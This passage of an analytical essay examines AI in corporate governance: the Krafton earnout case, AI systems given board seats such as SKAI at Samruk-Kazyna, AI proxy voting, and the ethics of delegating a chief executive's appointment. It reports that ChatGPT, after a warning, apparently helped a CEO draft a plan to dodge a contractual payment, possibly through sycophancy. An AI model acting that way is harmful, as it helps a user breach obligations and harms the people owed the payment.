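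Will rejected both arguments. The clause required an intentional act of dishonesty, which she interpreted as a deliberate attempt to deceive. Cleveland was working only about four hours a week, on a film adaptation, and McGuire had moved from programming to research on the social effects of games. But Krafton knew about both changes, and its finance staff had processed the founders' pay cuts from nearly $400,000 to $100,000. Will thought the downloads were wrong, but the three had made them to protect the studio's work during a takeover attempt. They kept the files confidential and returned them.

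She also found that the new justifications were pretexts. Krafton knew about the founders' reduced roles before it dismissed them but did not mention those roles in its letters, so it could not rely on them in court. She did not believe Krafton's witnesses when they said it would have fired the leaders of a $500 million acquisition over the downloads alone.

Will reinstated Gill as chief executive, with authority over the launch, and ordered Krafton to return his access to Steam. She did not reinstate the founders, because reinstating Gill was enough to restore the studio's independence. Krafton kept its right as owner to elect the studio's directors, but could not use those directors to block the launch. Will also extended the earnout period to 15 September 2026, adding the 258 days Gill had been out of his job. The sellers could still extend it by another six months. A second phase of the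 case would decide whether Krafton owed damages.

### What the court did not say about AI

*A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million* (Gioino, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that Will said executives must exercise independent human judgement and not outsource good-faith decisions to AI. Her opinion contains no such statement. She treats Kim's use of ChatGPT as part of the events and as evidence of Krafton's motives, and sets no rule about when executives may consult a chatbot.

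She had no need to, because the claim at trial was breach of contract. If a consultant had written the same plan, or Kim had written it himself, carrying it out would have broken the same promises. Fortis did not claim that Kim had failed in his duties to Krafton by relying on a chatbot, and the business judgment rule played no part in the decision. Lawyers will therefore learn little from this case about how a Delaware court would treat a director who followed ChatGPT's advice on an appointment.

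The chats probably mattered less to the result than some commentary implies. One example is the title of an article by three lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown, *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026). The chats helped to show that Krafton was looking for a way out of the payment, but Will had already concluded, from what the three leaders had done and what Krafton knew about it, that Krafton had no cause under the contract's own definition. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* is more convincing in its practical warning that an executive's own chats with an AI system may not have the legal protection that advice from a lawyer has.

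The record does not clearly show that Kim avoided or ignored his lawyers, although several reports said he did, among them 404 Media's *CEO Asks ChatGPT How to Void $250 Million Contract, Ignores His Lawyers*. Kim had brought in Krafton's legal department by the end of May, before the exchange with ChatGPT on 2 June, and the department later wrote the letter to the founders. GamesRadar+'s *Krafton CEO confirms he "actually searched on ChatGPT" for "faster answers"* reports his testimony that he had talked to the legal, finance, corporate and public relations teams, and had also used ChatGPT to get quicker answers. Will does not say what the lawyers advised, and the warning she quotes came from Park, who ran corporate development.

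### The settlement

With Gill back in charge, the studio released *Subnautica 2* in early access in May 2026, and it had sold more than four million copies by 1 July. The two sides settled that day, exactly a year after the dismissal letters. Gill left again, this time by agreement, and said that the next chief executive would come from outside. Engadget's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* reports that all the studio's staff, including those who joined after the sale, will receive bonuses in three annual instalments. Gill said the development team would get significantly more than the original deal provided. His claim is hard to check because Krafton's official disclosure gave no terms, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (문, 2026, *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*). The settlement ended the case before the court could rule on damages.

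The plan therefore failed in its main purpose. In the second quarter of 2026, Krafton made an operating profit of 410.9 billion won but recorded a net loss, partly because of the earnout, according to the same site's report, 문 (2026), *[종합] 크래프톤, 상반기 역대 최대 실적 …'PUBG·서브노티카2' 쌍끌이*. Kim was still chief executive when Krafton announced these results.

### Whether a human adviser would have stopped it

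Kim did consult a person. Park gave him an accurate warning before ChatGPT agreed with her, but he carried on. She had also told him that the game was not in such bad shape, which undercut the reason Krafton later gave for the dismissals. Another colleague, Thiago Oliveira, privately suspected that people at Krafton were inventing excuses not to pay. Kim already had good advice, so a more accurate chatbot would probably not have changed his mind.

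Other people helped Kim. Yoon suggested the takeover, the legal department wrote the demands, and someone had to lock the studio out of Steam. None of the tactics in the strategy required unusual expertise, so Krafton's staff could probably have devised something similar without ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have sped up the work and made Kim's wishes look like a professional plan. PC Gamer's *After Krafton denied its CEO consulted with ChatGPT on the Subnautica 2* reports that Kim acknowledged making dozens of queries a day about Krafton's business and compared the chatbot to a search engine. Unlike a search engine, however, ChatGPT wrote him a strategy for his own dispute.

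ChatGPT gave Kim an unwelcome answer about the contract, then helped him pursue his aim anyway. This could be sycophancy, or the model may have just followed a new instruction, and it is difficult to tell without the missing chats. PC Gamer reports that Kim also deleted the conversation about the no-deal scenario, and that he said he deleted the chats because OpenAI could use confidential company information for training. The strategy survives in the evidence because he sent it to Yoon. Nobody outside the case can see whether ChatGPT repeated its first answer or how Kim worded his request. He may have asked only how to protect the game's quality during a dispute, which would make the reply less troubling than if he had asked how to avoid paying.

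A human adviser can refuse to help, which ChatGPT apparently did not do here. Many people refused in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiments. An outside lawyer who thought the plan would breach the contract might have declined to draft it and insisted on explaining why. But Kim could have looked for another lawyer, and his own employees had obvious reasons to go along with him. GamesRadar+ reports that, during cross-examination, a lawyer for the studio's former leaders said Krafton executives had remarked that Kim should come back to Korea and "start working with humans". If they did say this, it does not seem to have slowed him down.

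Kim needed someone who could overrule him. Park could only warn him, but Krafton's directors had that power. They could have asked why the company wanted to replace a chief executive whose work nobody had criticised, and what it would gain if it still had to make the payment. Will does not mention the directors reviewing the plan, so the case does not show whether they would have stopped it.

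## Giving an AI system a seat or a vote

A director has more power than an adviser such as Maria Park at Krafton, because a vote counts even when the other directors dislike the reasons for it. Several companies say they have given an AI system a place on the board, and at least two of these systems have reportedly been given a vote. None is known to have voted on a chief executive, and the law in most countries does not let software be a director.

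### What power each system had

In May 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm that invested in biotechnology, announced that a program called VITAL had joined its board. In the press release, quoted in *Talk About Board Diversity! An Artificial Intelligence Director!* (2014), the firm called VITAL "an equal member" of the board. The program assessed possible investments on about 50 measures, including clinical trials, patents and share prices.

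Accounts of VITAL's power differ. Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* reported that VITAL would be the sixth member and would vote on each investment like the others. The Italian site FIRSTonline said the firm intended to give it a vote later, and other accounts call it an observer. AICD's *Alan Finkel AO on robo-directors and artificial general intelligence* reports that Finkel, an Australian scientist, said in a speech that the human directors had agreed not to invest without VITAL's approval.

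That last arrangement would be a veto, which is much stronger than one vote in six. A program with a veto over the choice of chief executive could block any candidate, however many directors supported that person. The directors would still make the choice, but only among the candidates the program did not block.

VITAL's real influence was probably smaller than any of these descriptions suggest. INSEAD Knowledge credits it with full voting power but says it was "really just a faster data analyst" whose recommendations people weighed. Gizmodo's *Venture Capital Firm Appoints Machine Intelligence As Board Member* expressed suspicion at the time that the firm wanted publicity. No account describes VITAL voting on an appointment, and its data covered companies to invest in rather than people to run them.

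Aiden Insight has a clearer status. International Holding Company, a large investment company in Abu Dhabi, made it a board observer in February 2024. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) describes it as a non-voting observer that analyses data and risks. It follows the directors' discussion in real time, and the company records its contributions in the minutes. That record gives it slightly more influence than a chatbot on a director's laptop. If it pointed out a gap in a candidate's record and the directors appointed the candidate anyway, the minutes would show that they had seen the warning. But INSEAD Knowledge notes that such tools cannot argue for their recommendations and often avoid contentious subjects, which would make them poor critics of a favoured candidate.

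Kazakhstan's government went furthest when it elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of Samruk-Kazyna on 26 September 2025. The state-owned fund holds the government's stakes in railways, energy and other industries and has $96 billion in assets. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced SKAI a week later as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. SKAI runs on a Kazakh large language model, and the fund has given it the board's decisions from 2008 onward.

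SKAI first attended a meeting that October. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge, and predicted that the fund would easily exceed its target. An analyst could have done the same, but Birchall reports that the fund's chief executive also said SKAI "voted on all the items".

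| System | Power on the board | Subject of its known work | Vote on an appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | A vote, a veto or an observer's seat, depending on the account | Investments in life sciences companies | None known |
| Aiden Insight | Contributes to discussion, no vote | Analysis for the whole board | None, since it cannot vote |
| SKAI | A vote, which the regulator considers unlawful | Every item on the board's agenda | Probably at least one, on a senior executive |

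Mark Freebairn of Odgers told Birchall that he knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, but he called this "very uncommon". He did not name the boards.

### Whether SKAI has voted on an appointment

On 14 November 2025, seven weeks after SKAI joined, the board elected A.E. Ospanov to the fund's management board, the team of executives under the chief executive. KASE's *Composition of Management Board of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025), a notice from Kazakhstan's stock exchange, records the decision but not who voted for it. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, from the fund's annual report, shows that SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings between its election and the end of the year. SKAI therefore probably voted on Ospanov's appointment, unless the board made it at the meeting SKAI missed.

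The new executive was the fund's managing director for digitalisation, and he has spoken for SKAI in public. In January 2026 he told reporters that it gives an opinion on each item and bases its vote on that opinion. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) quotes him as saying that SKAI, like the other directors, had voted in favour of nearly everything. So SKAI may have voted to promote someone with some responsibility for it. The fund's rules bar directors from voting when they have a conflict of interest, but depend on each director to declare it, and it is unclear who would do that for a program.

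The board changed its executive team again on 27 August 2026, according to KASE's *Composition of Management Board of Sovereign Wealth Fund "Samruk-Kazyna" changed* (2026). One member left and another joined. This notice doesn't list individual votes either.

SKAI has no vote on the chief executive, because the government makes that appointment. The board's nominating committee may recommend other executives but not the chief executive, and SKAI does not sit on it. A change of chief executive in late 2026 showed the limits of SKAI's role. Trend's *Former Astana mayor Zhenis Kassymbek takes helm of Samruk-Kazyna* (2026) reports that anti-corruption officers detained the chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, as a suspect on 12 November. On 1 December the government replaced him with the mayor of Astana, by a resolution that needed no vote from the board. Kemelova's *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head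 of Samruk Kazyna* (2026) reports that on the same day President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised ineffective boards of directors at the fund and called for a thorough reform. How this will affect SKAI is unknown.

SKAI's record so far is weak evidence about how an AI director would behave, because one more vote changes nothing when every director votes the same way. The votes may have been unanimous because the proposals were good. But a system guided by a board's past decisions may also learn that boards usually approve what managers propose, and it would then be least useful when the directors needed someone to object.

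### Who may be a director

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only a natural person (a human being) to be a director. An association of minority shareholders asked the financial regulator whether SKAI's appointment was lawful, and published the reply in January 2026. According to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* (2026), the regulator answered that the rule binds every joint-stock company, whoever owns it, and that an independent director must have professional judgement and bear personal responsibility.

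The fund had relied on a special law under which its sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, replies that this law covers who elects the directors but not who is eligible. (Yersain Ospanov is a lawyer at the firm Unicase, not the executive whom the board elected.) He also asks how SKAI could vote by post. In 2025 the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in absentia, with directors sending in ballots. Somebody presumably has to sign for SKAI, yet directors may not delegate their work. If an employee uploads the papers, configures the system and signs the ballot, a court might conclude that the employee had voted.

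SKAI has stayed on the board, but the fund now describes it more modestly. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists four independent directors, all human, and SKAI only as a member. HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft share-listing document for the state railway, calls it an additional member "on a pilot basis". SKAI may have survived partly because few people can challenge it. Under the company law, a director who was absent or voted against a decision, or a shareholder whose interests it harms, can ask a court to overturn it. The fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. Investors who do business with the fund have more reason to worry, and Ospanov advises them to get a written promise of compensation in case a court annuls a decision.

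Germany's Stock Corporation Act, like Delaware's statute, requires the members of both a company's boards to be natural persons. Members of the supervisory board also may not delegate their work to others. Britain's Companies Act is less strict. It requires at least one director to be an individual but allows a company to hold another seat. Software cannot take that seat because it is not a legal person.

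These rules are older than chatbots. Legislators were mostly thinking of companies that served as directors of other companies, which made it hard to find out who had made a decision and hold them accountable. The same concern applies to software. A court can order a human director to pay damages or ban them from running companies, and a regulator can check their background before they start. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ told Birchall that a bot cannot be personally responsible in law and that nobody can vouch that it is "fit and proper" to sit on a board.

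Some legal forms could give an AI system more influence. Astana's international financial centre, which has its own company law, allows legal entities to be directors, according to Ospanov. A company serving as a director could promise to vote as its software recommends, although people would still own and run it. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has proposed using a limited liability company, whose owners can arrange its management largely by contract. The founder would write an agreement binding the company to follow a program's output, then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. No court seems to have tested this.

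Romanova (2025), in *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods*, lists Bayern among the scholars who have argued for autonomous AI management. She also says that no country has legislated for it and that existing systems operate almost in a legal vacuum. This seems too strong, because a natural-person rule applies to them. Wyoming also passed a law in 2021 for companies run partly by smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed rules automatically and need not involve AI.

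Large listed companies are rarely organised in any of these ways. For an American corporation, the rules for choosing officers offer a more realistic route. Delaware's corporation statute leaves the method to the bylaws or the board, so a bylaw could conceivably give a program's ranking a fixed weight in the choice of chief executive without making the program a director. A court might reject such a bylaw, since the statute also puts the company's business under the board's direction. The directors could also agree informally to count the program's choice as a vote and then formally appoint the winner. Legally, each director would still have cast their own vote and would have to answer for it.

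### Votes cast by shareholders

The natural-person rule applies to directors, not to the shareholders who elect them. A shareholder can be a company or a fund, and can decide how to vote by any method consistent with its duties to its own clients. Samruk-Kazyna, for example, owns all of the state railway and has approved all nine of its directors, four of whom represent the fund. A system with a vote on the fund's board could therefore influence who runs the fund's companies, though there is no public sign that SKAI has voted on such an appointment.

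Large investors hold shares in thousands of companies, and many have relied on proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote at shareholder meetings. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business replaced these firms with its own AI system, Proxy IQ, for votes at American companies. The system analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to the portfolio managers.

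Formally this is an advisory role, but the number of votes makes careful review difficult. An investor in 3,000 companies that each put eight directors up for election has 24,000 decisions to make, most of them within a few months in spring. Spending ten minutes on each would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's working time. Most of these decisions are routine, so an investor could reasonably focus on the disputed ones, and would likely vote as recommended on the rest.

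The effect on the choice of chief executive is indirect, because the AI system recommends how to vote on directors and doesn't compare candidates for chief executive. In an ordinary election the effect is also small, because shareholders re-elect almost every director however one investor votes. But it can be decisive in a contested election. Suppose an activist investor nominates directors who have promised to replace the chief executive, and they are losing by 48% to 52%. If an investor with 5% of the shares changes sides because its AI system recommends it, they win by 53% to 47% and can dismiss the chief executive.

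Investors can also put pressure on a board without a contest. They can vote against the head of the nominating committee after a poor appointment, or against a chief executive who sits on the board. A board that expects such votes may choose a chief executive partly to avoid them.

AI may not make shareholder voting worse. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, have dominated proxy advice, and investors who follow them tend to make the same mistakes. An investor that builds its own AI system adds another opinion, though the benefit would shrink if many investors built their systems on the same few language models. Companies would also learn to write their annual reports to suit the software. Language models tend to rate text written by language models more highly, so an investor's system might support keeping a director because a model wrote the company's report.

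### Simulated boards and chief executives

Supporters of AI directors can cite simulations such as the INSEAD experiment, in which a board of chatbots mostly outscored boards of executives. Some INSEAD researchers expect that every board will eventually have an AI member, "perhaps one with a vote". But the experiment did not test a single program voting alongside human directors, an arrangement Kazakhstan has tried.

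An earlier experiment put a model in the chief executive's place. Between February and July 2024, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at the University of Cambridge had 344 people play a game in which each ran a car company. The players were students from Central and South Asia and senior executives of a South Asian bank. The game modelled the American car market from real data on sales and prices, and included shocks such as the Covid-19 pandemic. Players had to increase their company's market value for as long as they could before a virtual board dismissed them. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, beat the best human players on most measures, including market share and profit. But it handled sudden shocks badly, and the board dismissed it sooner than the best students, who had kept their strategies more flexible.

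GPT-4o is long out of date, so its weakness in a crisis is little evidence of how current models would do. The virtual board, a program that dismissed chief executives for missing targets, is more relevant to choosing a leader. It removed a player that was ahead on most of the usual measures. The dismissal may have been right, if the player had taken too much risk, or it may have punished bad luck. A human board would face the same question after a crash in demand, and would want to hear the chief executive's explanation before deciding. Any company that let software dismiss its chief executive would have to decide beforehand how much bad luck to allow for.

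Simulated meetings of this kind leave out much of what makes an appointment difficult. Everyone works from a prepared case, as the models did in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, whereas a real nominating committee has to find out what is missing from the file, often from people who would rather not say. In a real search, the preferred outsider may also ask for more money or turn the job down, and an internal candidate who loses may leave and take colleagues along. Real directors have to work with the person they choose, and some of them owe their seats to the departing chief executive. A simulation also ends when the assessors give their marks, years before anyone could know whether the appointment was good.

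### What a vote adds to advice

Samruk-Kazyna's board decides by simple majority. From late September 2025 until a seventh person joined on 20 December, it consisted of six people and SKAI, so SKAI would have decided any vote on which the people split three to three. With seven people on the board, SKAI could no longer break a tie between them, but it could turn a four-to-three vote in favour of a proposal into a four-to-four tie. The proposal would then fail unless the chair had a casting vote.

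There is a reasonable case for letting an AI system break ties. Suppose six directors choose between two finalists, and each has a 60% chance of picking the better one, independently of the others. They will split evenly about 28% of the time. Giving the chair a casting vote is then no better than tossing a coin, because it counts one opinion twice when three equally good judges are on each side. With that rule, the board would pick the better finalist 68% of the time. If ties were instead broken by an AI system that is right 65% of the time, independently of the directors, the figure would rise to 72%.

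That gain depends on the 65%, which nobody has measured for chief executives. It would shrink if the software relied on the same papers as the directors, or if it did worse on the close cases that produce ties. The board could get the same benefit without giving up the decision by keeping the software's recommendation sealed until the directors had voted, and opening it only after a tie. The directors would then have an opinion that had not influenced their own, and they could still reject it or keep looking.

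If an AI system has a vote, directors lose the freedom to ignore the system when it is wrong. Suppose a system opposes a finalist because it has confused her with someone of the same name whom a regulator once fined. If the system is an adviser, directors who notice the mistake can disregard the recommendation. If it has a vote, that vote counts until someone with the power to cancel it does so. A board could write a rule for cancelling the vote, but if a majority of directors can cancel it whenever they think it is wrong, the vote is only advice. Pippa Begg, the chief executive of Board Intelligence, made a similar distinction when she told Birchall that AI could one day interrupt a meeting to disagree, but that a formal legal vote would be "a dangerous leap".

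An AI system with a vote also has nothing to lose. Shareholders can sue or vote out a human director who takes a bribe to support a candidate. A director who objects strongly to an appointment can resign, which warns investors that something may be wrong. Switching off a program is easier than removing a person, but it does not punish the program or compensate anyone, and the threat of being switched off gives the program no reason to take more care.

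The people who can switch a program off can usually also change it. A government ministry owns SKAI's language model, and a company controlled by the fund owns its computers. The executive who explains SKAI's work reports to the fund's chief executive. This does not show that anyone has interfered with SKAI's votes. But the board is supposed to judge the chief executive, and one of its votes comes from a system that the chief executive's staff help to run. They could alter SKAI's instructions, leave a document out of its files, or test a proposal on it before the meeting and revise the proposal until the system voted yes. A board would have to put such a system under the control of someone who does not report to the chief executive before counting its vote on choosing or dismissing one.

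## The moral case for and against delegating the choice

Directors choose a chief executive on behalf of people who have little say, including employees who may lose their jobs if the directors choose badly. How much of that choice directors may hand to an AI system is therefore a moral question as well as a legal one. Some of the arguments apply to any use of AI, while others apply only if the system's output decides the appointment.

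### Arguments for using AI

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A board owes the company the best judgement it can reasonably get. An AI system judges some part of the choice better than the directors do alone. | The board should use the system for that part. |
| Consistency | Fairness requires a board to judge every candidate by the same standard. An AI system does this more reliably than directors do. | The board should let the system apply its criteria. |
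| Impartiality | Friendship should not decide an appointment. Directors have friends among the candidates, and an AI system has none. | The board should give the system's view some weight. |
| Dissent | Boards choose badly when directors keep their doubts to themselves. An AI system has no career or friendships to protect. | The board should ask the system for objections. |
| Harm from refusal | A bad chief executive harms many people. Refusing useful advice makes a bad appointment more likely. | A board needs a good reason to refuse. |

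Few people would dispute that directors owe the company their best available judgement, but whether an AI system would improve on it is much less certain. Formulas have predicted better than experts in ordinary hiring, but nobody has shown this for chief executives. Even if directors choose badly, software may choose worse. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the common argument that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement. They think it leaves out the emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people.

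If an AI system did assess candidates more accurately than directors, that could justify giving it something close to a deciding role, not just an advisory one. Case-by-case adjustments usually make a formula less accurate, so a board that cared only about accuracy might promise to follow the system's ranking unless the directors had relevant information that the system lacked.

Consistency matters for fairness as well as accuracy. If directors count one finalist's failed acquisition as experience and another's as recklessness, they wrong the second finalist. A fitted formula cannot apply such a double standard, but a chatbot can, since changing the order of the files can change its answer. However, a consistent rule can still wrong every candidate of a certain kind. The best reply is that a board can test the system repeatedly for this fault, which nobody can do with a director.

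Software has no personal ties to the candidates, which is an advantage, especially when the departing chief executive's allies on the board are backing a protégé. But a director who has worked with a candidate for ten years may know things that are in no file, and the board could hear that evidence without letting the director vote. A system without personal ties still isn't neutral, because models have other biases, including in favour of the companies that made them.

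The argument from dissent supports using AI as a critic, but giving the system a vote would add nothing to its objections. Using AI as a critic is also morally harmful if directors come to think that objecting is no longer their job. A director with a serious doubt should raise it, but may feel less need to once a chatbot has listed ten weaker ones.

Refusing to use AI can cause harm, though people who are wary of it often treat refusal as the safe choice. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes how Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure in 2018 and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The city went back to human judgement, which found them at a far lower rate. A board that ignores an AI tool's useful warning about a finalist could do similar harm, mostly to people outside the boardroom. However, workers could check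 the Flint tool's results by digging, and no tool for choosing chief executives has a comparable record. A board may reasonably refuse a tool because it doubts the tool's accuracy or fears leaking candidates' files, but discomfort with AI is not a good enough reason.

### What the company is for

Finalists often have different plans for the company. One may want to sell the research division and return the money to shareholders, while another wants to spend ten years building it up. A board that chooses between them is also choosing what the company should aim for. Data can help predict where each plan would lead, but they cannot show which result the company should pursue. If both claims are right, a forecast alone cannot settle the appointment.

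Suppose an AI system forecasts that finalist A would earn shareholders 9% a year and cut 1,000 jobs, while finalist B would earn them 7% and cut none. Let *w* be the number of percentage points of annual return that the board would give up to save those jobs:

A's score = 9 − *w*

B's score = 7

A is the better choice if *w* is below 2, and B is better if it is above 2. Even perfect forecasts would not give the board a value for *w*.

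Someone who thinks a company exists only to make money for its shareholders would set *w* at zero. But the directors would still have to choose between quick and slow returns and decide how much risk to accept, and finalists often differ on these points. The board could also survey shareholders and employees to estimate *w*, but somebody would still have to decide how much each group's wishes count.

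A harder objection to answer is that current language models can discuss questions about a company's purpose well, perhaps better than some directors. The argument against delegating the choice therefore has to rest on authority instead of ability. A philosopher might also reason about these questions better than the directors do, but shareholders did not elect the philosopher and cannot vote them out.

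Huq is sceptical of a general right to a human decision, but even he would keep machines out of morally charged judgements. He would also exclude them where nobody has a good measure of what they are supposed to predict, such as job performance. Choosing a chief executive usually involves morally charged judgements, and often there is no good measure of how well someone does the job.

An AI system can still advise on such a choice. It could show directors that they agree about the forecasts for A and B and disagree only about *w*, which would probably improve their discussion. The danger is that its recommendation could hide the value judgement. In this example, "A is the stronger candidate" is true only if *w* is below 2, though it sounds like a factual finding.

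### Nvidia's reversal

Suppose a chipmaker's board has to choose a new chief executive because its co-founder, who had led the company for 33 years, has resigned. Four days earlier, he told employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife. Intelligence officials allegedly linked one of the women, an executive, to a foreign intelligence service. The foreign government denies spying, and he disputes that she is its asset.

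On 17 November the board's chair, Harvey Jones, said that the directors had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and did not intend to reinstate him. Six days later they voted unanimously to reinstate him. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the board was satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead" after several meetings with him. The board had also consulted unnamed senior government officials and was confident that his return posed no risk to national security. Its investigation, run by independent directors, was still under way.

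The directors had to answer several different kinds of question.

| Question | Kind | What the answer depended on |
|---|---|---|
| How much would Nvidia lose without Huang? | Factual | A forecast, partly from public information |
| Would his return endanger national security? | Factual, but how much risk to accept is evaluative | Confidential information from officials |
| Had Nvidia complied with export controls? | Factual | Company records and unfinished inquiries |
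| Had he been candid with the board? | Mostly factual | Private meetings and what the directors already knew |
| Should a chief executive's private conduct cost them the job? | Evaluative | The directors' values |
| Should the board wait for its investigation to finish? | Evaluative | The value of a full inquiry compared with the cost of delay |
| How much should outside opinion count? | Evaluative | The directors' view of whom they serve |

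Noroeste reports that more than 100,000 people signed an open letter asking for Huang's return. President Donald Trump said on 16 November that he "would not mind" Huang's return and repeated his support on 20 November, according to Beebom's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO in Surprise U-Turn* (2026). CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026) quotes Trump as later saying that the country needed Huang's leadership. Outsiders cannot tell how much this public support influenced the directors compared with the meetings and the confidential advice.

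A chatbot given the public record could have estimated the cost of losing Huang and drafted conditions for his return, such as the committee of independent directors that the board set up to oversee export controls and national security. But it could not have judged the security risk, because the information was confidential, and it could have assessed his candour only from the directors' accounts of their meetings. These limits would have applied even if every question had been factual.

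The case supports the argument from values, but it also shows that facts can settle a decision when they are extreme enough. If officials had told the directors that company secrets had reached a foreign government, most boards would have refused to reinstate him whatever their other values. The directors received reassurance instead, so they still had to decide whether to wait for the inquiry and whether his conduct mattered.

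Nvidia's shares rose by more than 25% before trading opened that day. A model that measured success by share price would have rated the decision a success within hours. The rise suggests that investors thought Huang was very valuable to the company, but a director could still think the board should have finished its investigation first.

### Reasons that somebody holds

A board's decision can change the lives of employees and candidates, who may fairly expect the board to give them reasons. Those reasons must be ones that the people who decided believe and can defend. An AI system can produce text that reads like a reason even if nobody believes it. A board that lets the system decide therefore cannot give people the explanation it owes them.

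Human boards also often fail to give adequate reasons for their decisions. Nvidia's board published only a brief explanation for its reversal, and Krafton's stated grounds for dismissing the leaders of Unknown Worlds were pretexts. Huq points out that governments make many serious decisions without giving any reasons. But a court could question Krafton's executives and conclude that they did not believe what they had said. Questioning a chatbot would only produce more text, which may have little to do with how it reached its original answer.

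Directors can also adopt a chatbot's reasons as their own if they read its analysis, check it against the file and agree with it, just as they could adopt a colleague's. The argument is therefore an objection to approving a chatbot's recommendation without real review, but not to taking its advice.

The difference can be hard to see from outside. The Australian law blog AUSPUBLAW (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for an AI tool to read the hearing transcripts and evidence in disputes over unemployment benefits, then recommend a ruling and supply the analysis. A human referee who agreed would sign the ruling, while one who disagreed would have to revise it, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. This makes agreeing much easier than disagreeing. The plan was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee could hardly master a difficult case in that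 time, nor could a director master a chatbot's 30-page comparison of two finalists. One test is whether the director could defend the choice to a sceptical shareholder without the document.

Giving reasons also lets people correct mistakes. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. A rejected candidate can correct a factual mistake about her only if somebody tells her why she lost. Boards rarely tell unsuccessful candidates much, so this is a reason to improve the process with or without AI.

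### A candidate's claim to a human judge

Some people think a candidate has a right to be judged by other people. Being turned down for the top job can damage her career and reputation, and respect may require that a person consider her case first. If so, a board would wrong her by letting software reject her, even if the rejection was correct.

A version of this right exists in European law under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Huq examines four possible justifications for such a right: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the lack of individual attention in machine decisions, and wider harm to society. He finds that none supports a general right. Human decisions can be inaccurate and unexplained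 too, and a machine can take individual evidence into account.

Being judged by a machine might even be more dignified than being judged by a person. Huq notes that people can find it humiliating to have their faults examined by a powerful stranger who may dislike them, and that an impersonal process may be easier to bear. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that respects due process, privacy and equality, in place of a right to a human decision.

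The legal scholar Cary Coglianese agrees in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* and expects that people may one day demand machine decisions where these are better. He cites eBay as a sign that people can be content without a human judge. Customers who have used its automated tool for settling disputes are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who trade a lot probably have more disputes and would return anyway.

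These arguments do little to support letting software choose a chief executive. Huq writes about government decisions, and considers machines suitable for those that officials make in large numbers with plenty of past data. Appointing a chief executive is a rare, private decision with little data behind it. Coglianese also makes exceptions for unique circumstances and fundamental value choices, and many successions fit these exceptions fairly well.

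Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that this right has failed both to secure accurate decisions and to protect dignity. He suggests involving people before and after an automated decision, and in overseeing the system, whether or not they also take part in the decision itself. For a board, that might mean setting the criteria beforehand, hearing a candidate's challenge afterwards, and keeping the power to stop using the system.

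Public support may still help to establish such a right. Shany (2023) finds that advocates have justified new human rights with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. These criteria describe how new rights have gained recognition, so meeting them would not prove that this one is morally sound.

Finalists for chief executive seem to need a right to a human decision less than most applicants do, because they are usually powerful people with lawyers and other job offers. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for arrangements in which elites get human attention and everyone else gets automation. A company that uses software to reject warehouse applicants but insists on human judgement for its chief executive should be able to explain the difference. It could point to the value choices involved in picking a leader, but not to the dignity of the candidates,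 because warehouse applicants have just as much dignity.

### Public acceptance and legitimacy

A chief executive needs employees who will follow and investors who will keep their money in the company. If these people would not accept a leader chosen by software, delegating the choice would weaken that leader. This argument depends on how people would react, but no published survey seems to have covered software choosing a chief executive. The closest surveys cover AI systems that replace executives or make decisions about staff.

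Security Today's *Americans Oppose Replacing Corporate Leaders With AI* (2026) reports a survey of 2,180 adults by Watch Chest, a luxury watch retailer. Most opposed replacing top executives with AI but generally accepted AI as a tool for improving decisions. Only 21% of adults under 30 supported AI leadership, compared with 42% of those aged 45 to 60. Support was 16% among people earning less than $50,000 and 55% among those earning $150,000 to $199,999. A company's investors and its lower-paid staff might therefore react differently.

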